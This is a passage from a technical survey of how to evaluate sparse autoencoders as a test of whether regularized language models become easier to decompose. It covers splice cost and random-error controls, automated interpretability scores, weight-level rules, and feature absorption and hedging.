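Adapting only the later layers shows most clearly what is wrong with splice cost as a measure of decomposability. The splice cost falls even though the activations at the SAE's layer, the latents, the reconstruction error and any score computed from them all stay the same. If a regularizer produced the same fall, a researcher who looked only at splice cost could easily conclude that the activations had become easier to decompose.

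Karvonen also found that fine-tuning the SAE for a final 25 million tokens, on a mixture of squared error and KL divergence, cut the extra loss from splicing by 20–50%. A small trainable module placed after a fixed SAE achieved about 60% of that improvement, and rank-two changes to the SAE's own weights achieved more than half. Adding another correction after the fine-tuning helped little, which suggests that all these methods fix the same simple error.

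This matters when comparing two models, because a regularizer might happen to remove that error too. To check, a researcher can briefly fine-tune both models' SAEs in the same way. If splicing then raises the loss equally in both models, the regularizer probably did no more than a brief adjustment of the dictionary could do.

### Similar loss from different latents

*End-to-end* SAEs train from the start on how their reconstructions affect the model's predictions, usually by minimizing KL divergence together with squared error. This lets the SAE use its latents for whatever affects the output, but it also makes the increase in loss from splicing a less independent test, since the SAE has trained on almost the same quantity.

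In Karvonen's comparison, end-to-end SAEs scored notably lower on several other tests than SAEs that raised the loss by a similar amount when spliced in. One test checks whether changing a few latents can make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan without also changing the language it associates with Paris. Two others check whether deleting the latents for one concept removes that concept and leaves others alone. The end-to-end SAEs also had more absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on some cases it should cover because a more specific latent fires instead.

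This has at least two possible explanations. Karvonen suggests that the training data may be responsible. Ordinary SAEs train on activations shuffled from many texts, but end-to-end training has to run whole passages through the model, so each batch contains closely related tokens. Another possibility is that end-to-end SAEs represent the model's computation more faithfully, but that computation is too entangled to score well on the tests. The results do not settle which explanation is right. Either way, SAEs can raise the loss by similar amounts when spliced into the model and still have quite different sets of latents.

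Very different reconstructions can also give similar splice losses. When Karvonen fine-tuned an SAE on KL divergence alone, the prediction loss was almost the same as with the mixed objective, but the squared error was much worse. The later layers can reach similar predictions from different activations, so a reconstruction with a low splice loss need not be close to the original. Training all of the SAE's weights may also matter less to this measure than one would expect. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs with an encoder or decoder frozen at random values did only modestly worse on spliced loss and KL divergence than fully trained ones.

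### A model that tolerates errors

Splice cost depends on how large the SAE's errors are and on how strongly the model reacts to them. For a small error e = x̂ − x, the KL divergence between the original and spliced predictions is approximately

KL ≈ ½ eᵀFe

where the matrix F, the Fisher information, describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to a change in each direction. If the errors point equally in all d directions, the average is

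KL ≈ ½ · (tr F / d) · mean ‖e‖²

where tr F is the sum of the diagonal entries of F, treated here as the same for every token. Halving the model's sensitivity therefore has the same effect as halving the SAE's squared error. Splice cost behaves similarly when the model's probabilities are accurate.

Training changes how sensitive a model's output is to changes in its activations. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved in small steps between two prompts' activations after a model's first layer. At each step they measured how far the activations after the last layer had moved. In models with random weights, the output changed at a nearly steady rate. In trained models, it typically barely changed, jumped suddenly, then barely changed again. The jump became sharper with more training and in larger models of the OLMo and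 Qwen2 families. They saw similar behaviour in several other families, but not in Gemma.

They call the flat stretches *stable regions*. An SAE error that stays inside one has little effect on the prediction, while a slightly larger error that crosses the boundary may have a big effect. The formula above therefore works only for small errors, and a modest difference in reconstruction can produce a large difference in the loss increase from splicing. If a regularizer widens these regions, that increase can shrink with no improvement in the SAE. Adversarial training, which Elimadi applied to GPT-2, is an obvious candidate for this effect because it is meant to make a model's output less sensitive to small changes.

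Tolerance might even be a sign of superposition. A model with overlapping features has to keep the interference between them from affecting its output. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) notes that toy models of computation in superposition motivated the idea that a model should respond more strongly to changes along its real features than to other changes. If this is right, a regularizer that reduced superposition could also reduce the model's need for tolerance. Splicing in the reconstruction might then increase the loss by more than before, even though the activations had become easier to decompose.

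### Splicing in random errors of the same size

A researcher can measure tolerance separately by adding a random vector to each token's original activation in place of the SAE's error, scaled to the same length as that error. The rise in loss under this control shows how much harm an error of that size does when its direction is unrelated to the dictionary.

The result depends heavily on the kind of random vector. An earlier experiment on GPT-2 Small's residual stream drew random vectors with every direction equally likely. Splicing in the SAE's reconstruction changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as these vectors did, measured by KL divergence. This seemed to show that SAE errors are unusually harmful. Lee and Heimersheim reproduced the gap but argued that the comparison was unfair. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, while these random vectors lie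 mostly along directions in which the activations hardly vary.

One alternative baseline used the difference between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and the other used the difference between two real activations from elsewhere in the data. Neither involved the original activation, because moving towards another activation partly subtracts the original, which is especially disruptive. The KL divergence with these baselines was generally much closer to that of the SAE, though the match varied considerably between layers. At layer 6, the baseline and SAE divergences were nearly the same for SAEs with a range of L0 values.

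So the SAE's errors did about as much harm as other errors of similar size and shape. This is less alarming than the original finding, but still disappointing, since one might hope that an SAE would preserve the parts of the activation that most affect the model's output.

To compare two models, the control needs random errors drawn from each model's own covariance. It also needs errors at a common size, measured as a fraction of each model's activation variance, to show whether one model is more tolerant. The following numbers are invented:

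| Model | SAE's FVU | Splice cost | Cost of random error at the SAE's FVU | Cost of random error at an FVU of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Regularized, version 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Regularized, version 2 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Both regularizers roughly halve the increase in loss from splicing. Version 1 does so only by making the model more tolerant of errors, since its SAE has the same FVU as the baseline's and random errors raise the model's loss half as much. Version 2 is exactly as tolerant as the baseline, and its loss rises less because its SAE makes smaller errors. Those smaller errors still need the geometry checks that apply to any comparison of FVU.

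In all three rows, splicing in the reconstruction raises the loss about 1.1 times as much as adding random error of the same size. This ratio alone would miss the improvement in version 2, because it only compares the SAE's errors with random errors of the same size. Researchers therefore need the loss increase from random error as well as the ratio.

Matching error size token by token matters because SAE errors are far from random. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm. Larger SAEs also have high error in mostly the same contexts as smaller ones. A control that matched only the average size would put larger errors on tokens that the SAE reconstructs well, so the difference in loss could reflect which tokens the errors fell on instead of how the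 model responds to them.

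## Automated interpretability scores

An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately and leave the model's predictions almost unchanged even if nobody can describe its latents. Automated interpretability scores measure how well a description of a latent predicts where it is active. One language model reads text on which the latent is active and writes a short description of what activates it. A second model, the judge, uses only that description to predict where the latent is active in other text. The procedure also works on neurons, so a researcher can score a regularized model without training an SAE.

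### From activating text to a score

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, using GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2. Later versions keep the same steps. For *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens through a model and recorded where each SAE latent was active. For each latent, they gave Llama 3.1 70B forty passages of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked, and asked for a description. They then gave a judge the description and a different set of passages.

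The judge's task varies. In *simulation*, the original version, the judge predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. In *detection*, the judge predicts which passages activate the latent. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge predicts whether the latent fires on the marked tokens.

EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, uses the example of a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose that the description is just "the word 'stop'", and that the test has these four invented passages:

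| Passage | Actual activation | Prediction from the description |
|---|---|---|
| we don't stop here | 8 on "stop" | active on "stop" |
| it won't stop raining | 6 on "stop" | active on "stop" |
| the bus stop was empty | none | active on "stop" |
| she bought green apples | none | none |

- **Detection:** the judge is right about three passages out of four, or 75%.
- **Fuzzing:** if the marks are on "stop" in the first passage and "raining" in the second, the judge accepts the first and rejects the second, for a score of 100%.
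- **Simulation:** if the judge predicts the same activation for every "stop" and zero for every other word, the correlation over the 17 words is 0.78. Over the first two passages alone it is 0.99.

The description is wrong, and only the bus stop reveals it. With another random sentence in its place, detection would also give 100%.

Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Fuzzing and detection also cost less than a fifth as much as simulation, so a researcher can test each latent on more passages.

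More capable models write better descriptions and judge them more accurately, which raises the score even if the latents haven't changed. Comparing two trained models therefore requires the same describer, judge, prompts and source of text. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found that such choices can affect scores more than the design of the SAE does.

### Softmax linear units, judged by eye

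Before anyone automated interpretability scoring, people judged neurons by eye. For *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), evaluators at Anthropic spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading about 20 text snippets on which it fired strongly. They marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. They compared models with the softmax linear unit (SoLU) to ordinary ones at five sizes, judging 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model a neuron came from.

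In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. At 64 layers, the share was 42% with SoLU and 33% without it. With 60 neurons evaluated per model, that nine-point gap is about one standard error.

The SoLU models also predicted text about as well as the ordinary ones, but only because of an extra normalization step after the activation function. Without it, a SoLU model performed like an ordinary model 30–50% smaller. A 16-layer model with the normalization but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models on interpretability, so the normalization may account for part of the gain.

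To check whether the normalization step was also amplifying features that SoLU had hidden, one evaluator sorted about a thousand passages for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After normalization, passages that activated the neuron weakly were much more likely to be unrelated to either word. This suggests that normalization was amplifying hidden features, although the check was informal and not blinded.

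Anthropic later added a note saying it had become more pessimistic about the measure. Strong activations show only whether a neuron has one meaning when it fires strongly. The note says they are probably a poor guide for experiments on architecture, because a change may give a neuron's strong activations a single meaning while its weak ones still have several.

Automated scores soon agreed with the human judgements. When OpenAI announced the work by Bills and colleagues in 2023, it reported that training models with different activation functions had improved the scores of their neurons' descriptions. It also found that just over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but that most of those neurons were "not very interesting".

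### The Sparse Transformer and its two controls

SoLU only suppresses weaker neurons, while a TopK constraint turns them off. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer language models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. In their main model, each feed-forward layer has 8,192 neurons, of which only the eight most active on each token keep their values and the rest output zero.

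GPT-4o-mini described 100 randomly chosen neurons from each model, basing each description on the passages that activated the neuron most. It then used the description to classify 20 held-out passages, of which 10 activated the neuron and 10 did not. Guessing would give a score of 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
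| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The loss-matched control is needed because a model that has learned less may have simpler neurons. But this control has only an eighth as many neurons as the sparse model, and extra neurons alone could raise the score by reducing the need for features to share neurons. The dense models' scores do rise with width, but the width-matched control shows that width alone does not produce a score near 0.866. The width-matched control cannot replace the loss-matched one, because it predicts text better than the sparse model does.

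No dense model in the comparison matches the sparse one on both loss and width. Korznikov and colleagues released checkpoints from every tenth of training, so a researcher could look for an earlier checkpoint of the wide dense model with the same loss as the finished sparse model. That would be a useful third control, although a partly trained model may differ in other ways.

Korznikov and colleagues describe the gain over the loss-matched model as 43%, which understates the difference because guessing alone would score 0.5. Measured from 0.5, the sparse model's score is 3.5 times that of the loss-matched model and 2.2 times that of the width-matched one. The intervals are narrow enough that the choice of neurons is unlikely to explain these gaps. But Korznikov and colleagues trained one model per setting, all with the same random seed, so the intervals don't include variation between training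 runs.

The result is strong evidence that this constraint makes neurons easier to describe, but it doesn't show that the model is easier to decompose. A dense model may represent the same features along directions that don't line up with its neurons, and a newly trained SAE might find them. To test this, a researcher would need to train a new SAE on each model and score the SAEs' latents as well as the models' neurons.

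Hidden features are also less of a concern here than with SoLU, since a neuron with an output of zero can't carry information. Features could still be hidden in the attention layers, which the constraint does not affect, or in the weaker activations of the eight neurons that remain on. The scoring does little to test those weaker activations, because it samples active passages in proportion to how strongly the neuron fires.

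### Scoring individual weights

A regularizer that sets most weights to zero calls for a different unit of analysis, the individual weight. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short rule could identify when a weight matters. They set the weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write 100 candidate rules. Each rule is a small Python function that takes the tokens and returns true or false at each position. Because the rules are code, the method needs no judge.

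To score a rule, they measured the model's loss in four conditions: with the weight in place (H_orig), with the weight removed everywhere (H_removed), with the weight active only where the rule is true (H_true), and with the weight active only where the rule is false (H_false). Then

recovery = (H_removed − H_true) / (H_removed − H_orig)

inverse = (H_removed − H_false) / (H_removed − H_orig)

Recovery is the share of a weight's effect that returns when the weight is active only where it matters according to the rule. Inverse is the share that returns when the weight is active everywhere else. A good rule has high recovery and low inverse, so the score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. The passing threshold is 0.75. As an invented example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0010. If the loss is 2.0001 with the weight active only where the rule is true, and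 2.0009 with it active only where the rule is false, recovery is 0.9, inverse is 0.1 and the score is 0.9.

A rule that is always true would get a perfect score, with a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%, without distinguishing between positions. The *coverage* requirement is therefore that a rule must be true somewhere, but at no more than half of all positions. This limit is loose, and a rule that is true at 40% of positions could still pass. Many rules are much more specific. For one weight in a model trained on Python code, the rule "the token is 'import' or 'from'" had a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%.

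Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then tested each weight's best rule on new text. Their strictest measure, the *robust* rate, counts a weight only if its average score over ten new samples is above the threshold and reliably higher than the score an uninterpretable weight would get.

| Model | Same text | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
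| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of the nonzero weights sampled from the feed-forward layers. The two models trained on stories are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The ratio of their percentages is 1.6 on the text that produced the rules and 6.4 on the robust measure, so much of the dense models' apparent interpretability was specific to one sample of text. Comparing 15% with 0.4% is less informative because those two models differ in data and design as well as sparsity.

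Rates also don't show how many weights there are to explain. About 98% of the sparse story model's weights are zero. If that share holds in the sampled layers, 10,000 weight positions contain 200 nonzero weights, of which about 19 have a robust rule and 181 do not. In the dense model, about 150 of the 10,000 have a robust rule and 9,850 do not, so the sparse model has fewer interpretable weights but also far fewer unexplained ones.

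Individual weights also tend to matter more in the sparse models, which makes their effects easier to measure. This can't fully explain the sparse models' advantage, since they still did better among weights with effects of similar size. Changing the language model that wrote the rules moved the absolute rates by up to about 30 percentage points but didn't change the order of the four models, so the order is more reliable than the rates.

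Even a perfect rule describes only when a weight matters, not what the weight computes. It can still add detail to a neuron's description. In the code model, the rules for one neuron's nine nonzero input weights distinguish between one-, two- and three-digit numbers, though the neuron seems simply to detect numbers.

### Latents tied to single tokens

Most of the rules that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found depend on just one token, and few depend on more than two or three neighbouring tokens. A Python function cannot easily express a rule such as "this refers to a person". A regularizer could therefore raise the score by tying each part of the model to particular words. It could raise scores for SAE latents and neurons in the same way, because an explanation such as "the word 'plan'" is easier to write and to check than a description of an argument's tone.

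There is some evidence that sparsity makes neurons respond to fewer distinct tokens. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) limited most layers of a transformer to 64 active entries per token. They measured the entropy of each neuron's activity over the vocabulary, which is low when the neuron responds to few distinct tokens. In their 24-layer models, it was between 6 and 7 at every constrained layer, while in ordinary models it was above 9 in the early layers and 8 to 9 near the output. If these are natural logarithms, an entropy of 6.5 corresponds to responding equally to about 670 tokens, and 9.4 to about 12,000. However, the constrained model predicted held-out text less well, with a perplexity of 14.96 compared with 11.76 for the ordinary model when each activation had 1,024 entries.

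A latent that activates on only one token may be a real part of how the model works. But if the average score rises only because there are more such latents, nothing that was previously obscure has become easier to describe. Simple token detectors may also help explain why SAEs fitted to transformers with random weights can score as well as SAEs fitted to trained transformers.

EleutherAI directly tests whether a latent responds to a token regardless of context. The test places a token that activates the latent among 19 random tokens and checks whether the latent still fires. If it nearly always does, context hardly matters. A researcher comparing two models can report the share of such latents in each, then compare scores for the rest. A separate baseline replaces the written description with a table of the latent's average response to each token. Bills and colleagues used baselines of this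 kind to find neurons with less trivial behavior.

### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

Random text is a weak test of whether a description is too broad, because most random passages look nothing like the ones that activate the latent. If a latent fires on "stop" but not in "bus stop", the description "the word 'stop'" can still get a perfect score unless the test includes a bus stop. This matters more when a regularizer makes latents more specific, since a vague description can then pass without capturing what makes each latent different. A better test includes passages that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the latent. EleutherAI tried taking these from latents with similar decoder directions, though its method did not fully account for latents that fire together.

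Descriptions based only on the strongest activations have the opposite fault. Paulo and colleagues found that they were concise and accurate for strong activations but missed many weaker ones. Test passages that also come from the top of the range won't reveal this failure. Descriptions based on the whole range covered more cases but were sometimes too vague.

Both the description and the test should therefore use passages from across the activation range. EleutherAI's detection test used five passages from each tenth of each latent's activation range, plus 20 random passages that did not activate it. When comparing two models, it helps to plot the score separately for each tenth. If a regularizer has the effect SoLU seems to have had, the score will improve at the top of the range and stay low or fall at the bottom.

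### Sensitivity tests

Sampling passages from the whole activation range still selects only text on which the latent fires, so it provides little evidence about similar text on which the latent doesn't fire. A latent for harmful requests might fire on only half of such requests and still score well, because randomly chosen passages on which it doesn't fire would rarely contain a harmful request.

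Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this without using descriptions. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a latent and asked for ten more like them. A latent's *sensitivity* is the fraction of the new texts that activate it. In a million-latent SAE for Gemma-2-2B, 1,347 of the latents they tested had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

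That is only about 6%, so most high-scoring latents also had reasonable sensitivity. But the two measures were only weakly correlated (0.24), and the text generator did not seem to be the cause of low sensitivity. When people compared texts that failed to activate a latent with texts that did, they rated 79% of the failures "indistinguishable", compared with 83% for real activating passages.

Wider SAEs had lower average sensitivity, which is another reason to match the width of the two models' SAEs. The researcher also has to check how many latents the test excludes for each model. Tian and colleagues excluded latents with too few examples in two million tokens, and latents that often stopped firing when the passages were shortened. These exclusions removed 79% of the sampled latents in the million-latent SAE. If a regularizer made latents fire less often or depend more on long context,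 the test would exclude the latents that had changed.

### Intruder tests

A latent can be clear and still get a low score because its description is bad. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid this problem by not asking for a description. A person or language model sees five passages and has to find the one that does not activate the latent. The other four all come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

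Paulo and Belrose did this themselves for 56 latents from the small language model SmolLM2 and were right 65% of the time, or 78% for the strongest activations. The rank correlation between their scores and those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.85. Paulo and colleagues found weaker agreement for simulation, detection and fuzzing, although in that study the people and the language models did slightly different tasks.

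The test doesn't depend on the describer's skill or require a latent's meaning to fit in a sentence. It is still very easy for latents tied to single tokens. The highlighting may also reveal the intruder. It marks the tokens that activate the latent in the four activating passages but random tokens in the intruder, and these may look out of place even to someone who doesn't know what the latent does. In human tests on vision models, people similarly scored above chance by eliminating wrong answers. One control is to highlight tokens in the intruder that activate some other latent. Another is to take the four matching passages from four different latents and check that accuracy falls to the chance level of 20%.

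### Which latents enter the average

All these scores are averages over a sample, so the choice of sample can decide the result of a comparison. Korznikov and colleagues chose neurons at random, which is the right starting point. But even random samples are usually filtered, because latents that hardly ever fire can't be scored. Van der Ben and colleagues found that requiring ten activating passages per latent removed 51% of the latents sampled from one SAE.

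Suppose that 90% of the baseline model's latents pass the filter, with an average detection score of 0.80, and that only 50% of the regularized model's latents pass, with an average of 0.90. If the excluded latents count as 0.5, the score for guessing, the averages become 0.77 for the baseline and 0.70 for the regularized model. This is probably too harsh, since a rare latent may still have a clear meaning. But when the ranking of two models depends on the score given to excluded latents, the average alone can't support a claim that the regularizer helped.

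## Feature splitting and absorption

A latent can have an accurate description and still fail to fire on some of the text that the description covers. Two phenomena in SAEs help explain this. In *feature splitting*, several more specific latents represent one general feature. For example, an SAE may have one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. Both are easy to describe, and together they cover the general feature. *Absorption* is a more serious problem. A latent for words starting with S may fire on nearly all of them but not on "short", because a latent for the word "short" fires instead. Someone reading the text that activates the S latent would have no reason to suspect that it misses "short".

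### Why a sparsity penalty favours absorption

Suppose that a model has a "gray" feature and an "elephant" feature, with directions g and e that have length one and are at right angles. Elephants are always gray, but many other things are gray too. Let 20% of tokens be gray without an elephant, and 5% be gray elephants. An SAE with two latents can represent them in two ways:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
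|---|---|---|
| Gray, no elephant (g) | "gray" at 1 | "gray" at 1 |
| Gray elephant (g + e) | "gray" at 1, "elephant" at 1 | "elephant" at 1.41 |
| Average L0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average sum of activations | 0.30 | 0.27 |

With absorption, the elephant latent's direction is (g + e)/√2, so this latent reconstructs a gray elephant by itself with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The gray latent's encoder direction is g − e, which gives 1 − 1 = 0 on a gray elephant, so that latent stays off. The solutions with and without absorption both reconstruct every token perfectly, but the sparsity penalty is lower when a gray elephant activates one latent instead of two. Training therefore favours absorption, even though the "gray" latent then represents "gray, except elephants".

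Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved that the sparsity penalty falls steadily as absorption increases from none to complete, while reconstruction stays perfect. They also trained a four-latent SAE on synthetic data with four features, two of which occurred as often as gray and elephant do here. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the rarer of those two could occur only alongside the more common one, the SAE learned the absorbed solution.

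Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the general feature varied, its latent still fired on tokens with both features, but with an activation of 0.22 instead of 1. TopK-style SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but they absorb features too, because switching off one latent lets another fire.

### The first-letter test

Measuring absorption in a language model requires a general feature whose cases are all known in advance. Chanin and colleagues used spelling, since anyone can check which letter a word starts with. Their test has five steps:

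1. Prompt the model to name the first letter of a word, after a few solved examples, and record its activation at the word. For each letter, train a linear classifier, or *probe*, to recognize from these activations the words that start with it. The probe's weights give a direction for the letter.
2. Find the SAE's main latents for the letter with *k-sparse probing*, which trains a classifier on only the k most useful latents. Start with one latent and add more. If an extra latent raises the classifier's F1 score (which combines precision and recall, and is at most 1) by more than 0.03, count it as a split and treat it as another main latent.
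3. Among held-out words, find those that the probe classifies correctly but on which no main latent fires.
4. For each of these words, estimate how much setting each latent to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct letter. Count the word as absorbed if one latent's effect is at least 1.0 larger than any other's, and if its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's.
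5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe classified correctly.

*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) illustrates the score with ten words. The main latent for the letter S fires on "sand", "sun", "sea", "soap", "star", "slow" and "sharp", but not on "short", "small" or "sound". A second latent covers "short" and "small", and a third covers "sound". If the probe recognizes all ten words, the main latent's recall is 70% and the absorption rate is 3/10, or 30%.

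If no other latent covered "sound", the word would be an ordinary miss and the rate would be 20%. The rate would also be 20% if two latents shared "sound" equally, since neither would have a clear lead, or if the main latent fired on it very weakly. Chanin and colleagues therefore think their score probably underestimates absorption.

Karvonen and colleagues revised the score to include such cases. They measure how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction. If the main latents supply less than the activation itself contains, the word's score is

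absorption = A / (A + M)

where M is the main latents' contribution and A is the total from all other latents that contribute positively. If the activation contains 1.0, the main latents supply 0.2 and the others supply 0.6, the score is 0.75. This *fractional* score works at every layer. The original works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention then moves the spelling information away from the word.

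The revised score can add up small overlaps with many unrelated latents, because the benchmark's settings require no minimum contribution from the other latents or alignment with the probe. A regularizer that made directions overlap less might therefore lower the score without changing when the main latents fire. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also reports *full absorption*, which requires every main latent to be off and one other latent to supply at least 40% of what the activation contains.

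### How the rate changes when the model does not

Chanin and colleagues tested the public Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and SAEs they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They found absorption in every SAE.

Their clearest case comes from layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, in a 16,000-latent SAE with an L0 of 59. One latent identified words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short"; a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction aligned only about a fifth as well with the S probe as the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero had an effect above 6 on the model's preference for S, while every other latent's effect was well below 0.5. The effect was no longer significant when they removed the S direction from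 the "short" latent before setting it to zero. The model was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from a latent that seemed to represent something else.

The absorption rate rose as L0 fell and as the SAE became wider. Karvonen and colleagues found the same pattern on Gemma-2-2B with SAEs of 4,000 to 65,000 latents, except that Matryoshka SAEs got only slightly worse with width. No L0 is obviously the right one for measuring the rate. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, latents at low L0 were precise but missed many words, and at higher L0 they caught more words but also fired on wrong ones. The average F1 was best at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second, but the best L0 varied between letters.

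Absorption also depends on how researchers train the SAE. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reduced absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B by disrupting word co-occurrence patterns during SAE training. Gupte and colleagues measured fractional absorption of 43% with public SAEs for Mistral-7B and 10% with public SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, but different people trained the two sets, so the gap is poor evidence of a difference between the models.

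### Feature hedging

Absorption requires a latent for each of the two features. An SAE too narrow for that instead mixes correlated features into one latent. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this mistake *hedging*.

Suppose the SAE in the elephant example has only one latent. If the latent represents only gray, the squared error is 1 on each gray elephant, for an average of 0.05. If the latent's direction is g + 0.24e, rescaled to length one, the average error falls to 0.038. The synthetic experiment in *Feature Hedging* used features with these same frequencies, and the SAE learned nearly this mixture. A stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent the mixing, because the latent fires on the same tokens either way.

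To measure hedging in language models, the three researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. They also trained an unextended copy on the same data, then measured how far the original latents' directions had moved along the new latents' directions, compared with random directions. If a latent had been carrying part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. In one example, adding a latent for CSS stylesheets removed part of a latent for "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link to stylesheets.

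On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was far worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest width tested. L0 had much less effect than width. Narrowing an SAE to reduce absorption will therefore probably increase hedging.

Matryoshka SAEs involve a similar trade-off. Their small inner dictionaries must reconstruct activations without help from the outer latents, which discourages gaps in the general latents. But the inner dictionaries are narrow, which causes hedging. *Feature Hedging* tested SAEs that weighted each inner dictionary's loss at a fixed multiple of the next larger one's. A multiplier of 0 gives an ordinary SAE and 1 gives a standard Matryoshka SAE. With ten training runs per setting, a multiplier of about 0.75 gave better results than either extreme on splitting, sparse probing and one test of removing concepts selectively, and still did well on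 absorption. But higher multipliers did better on the test of removing spurious correlations.

This trade-off complicates comparisons between models because it depends on the number of latents relative to the number of features. If a regularizer makes a model drop some of its features, an SAE of the same width covers a larger share of those that remain. Hedging should then fall, and absorption may rise. If the regularized model represents more features, the opposite may happen. A lower absorption rate is therefore more convincing evidence that a model has become easier to decompose when hedging has not increased.

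### Separating the meanings of a word

If an SAE uses the same latent for "space" in "outer space" and in "the space between his teeth", it has failed to separate two meanings. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAE designs with a better trade-off between error and L0 are better at separating meanings. The researchers used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the other half. For each pair, they checked whether the most active latent on the word was the same in both sentences, which ideally happens only when the meaning is the same.

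On GPT-2 Small, ReLU SAEs had the highest F1, followed by JumpReLU SAEs, which set activations below a threshold to zero. TopK SAEs had the lowest F1, although researchers had developed both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs to improve the trade-off between error and L0. From about the sixth layer on, SAEs more often used different latents for different meanings, even though error and L0 also rose.

The ranking of designs is weaker evidence than it looks. The TopK SAEs had between 96 and 384 active latents for activations with only 768 entries, which is much less sparse than usual. F1 also has a high baseline. An SAE whose most active latent depended only on the word, and never on its meaning, would have an F1 of 0.67 (recall 1, precision 0.5) but an accuracy of 50%, so accuracy is the safer score here. Splitting also lowers the score, because two sentences that use the word with the same meaning may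 activate different specific latents. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the most active latent may have nothing to do with the word's meaning.

A comparison of two models can also be misleading if a regularizer makes one of them worse at using context. That model's SAE may then separate meanings less well simply because its activations do. A researcher can check this by training a probe on each model's activations to tell the meanings apart.

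### What a change in the rate says about the model

The word "short" starts with S regardless of how a model is trained. If two models both represent the word and its first letter, their SAEs can both use one fewer active latent by absorbing the first-letter feature into the latent for "short". A regularizer may therefore make a model easier to decompose in other ways and leave absorption unchanged. If the absorption rate does change, the cause could be the model's features, but it could also be the scale of its activations, the fit of the SAE or the set of words tested.

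Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, give a formula that helps with the question of scale. They consider a family such as fruit, in which each member's direction is a shared part plus its own part of size α. When k members are active together, an SAE can use one latent for each, which costs λk and leaves no error. Or it can use a single latent for the family, which costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The single latent is at least as cheap when

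λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

Here the general latent replaces the specific ones, and the first-letter test does not measure that. Zhang and colleagues warn that researchers use "absorption" in three senses: which directions the dictionary contains, whether a specific latent fires on a given input, and whether a latent has gaps in its coverage.

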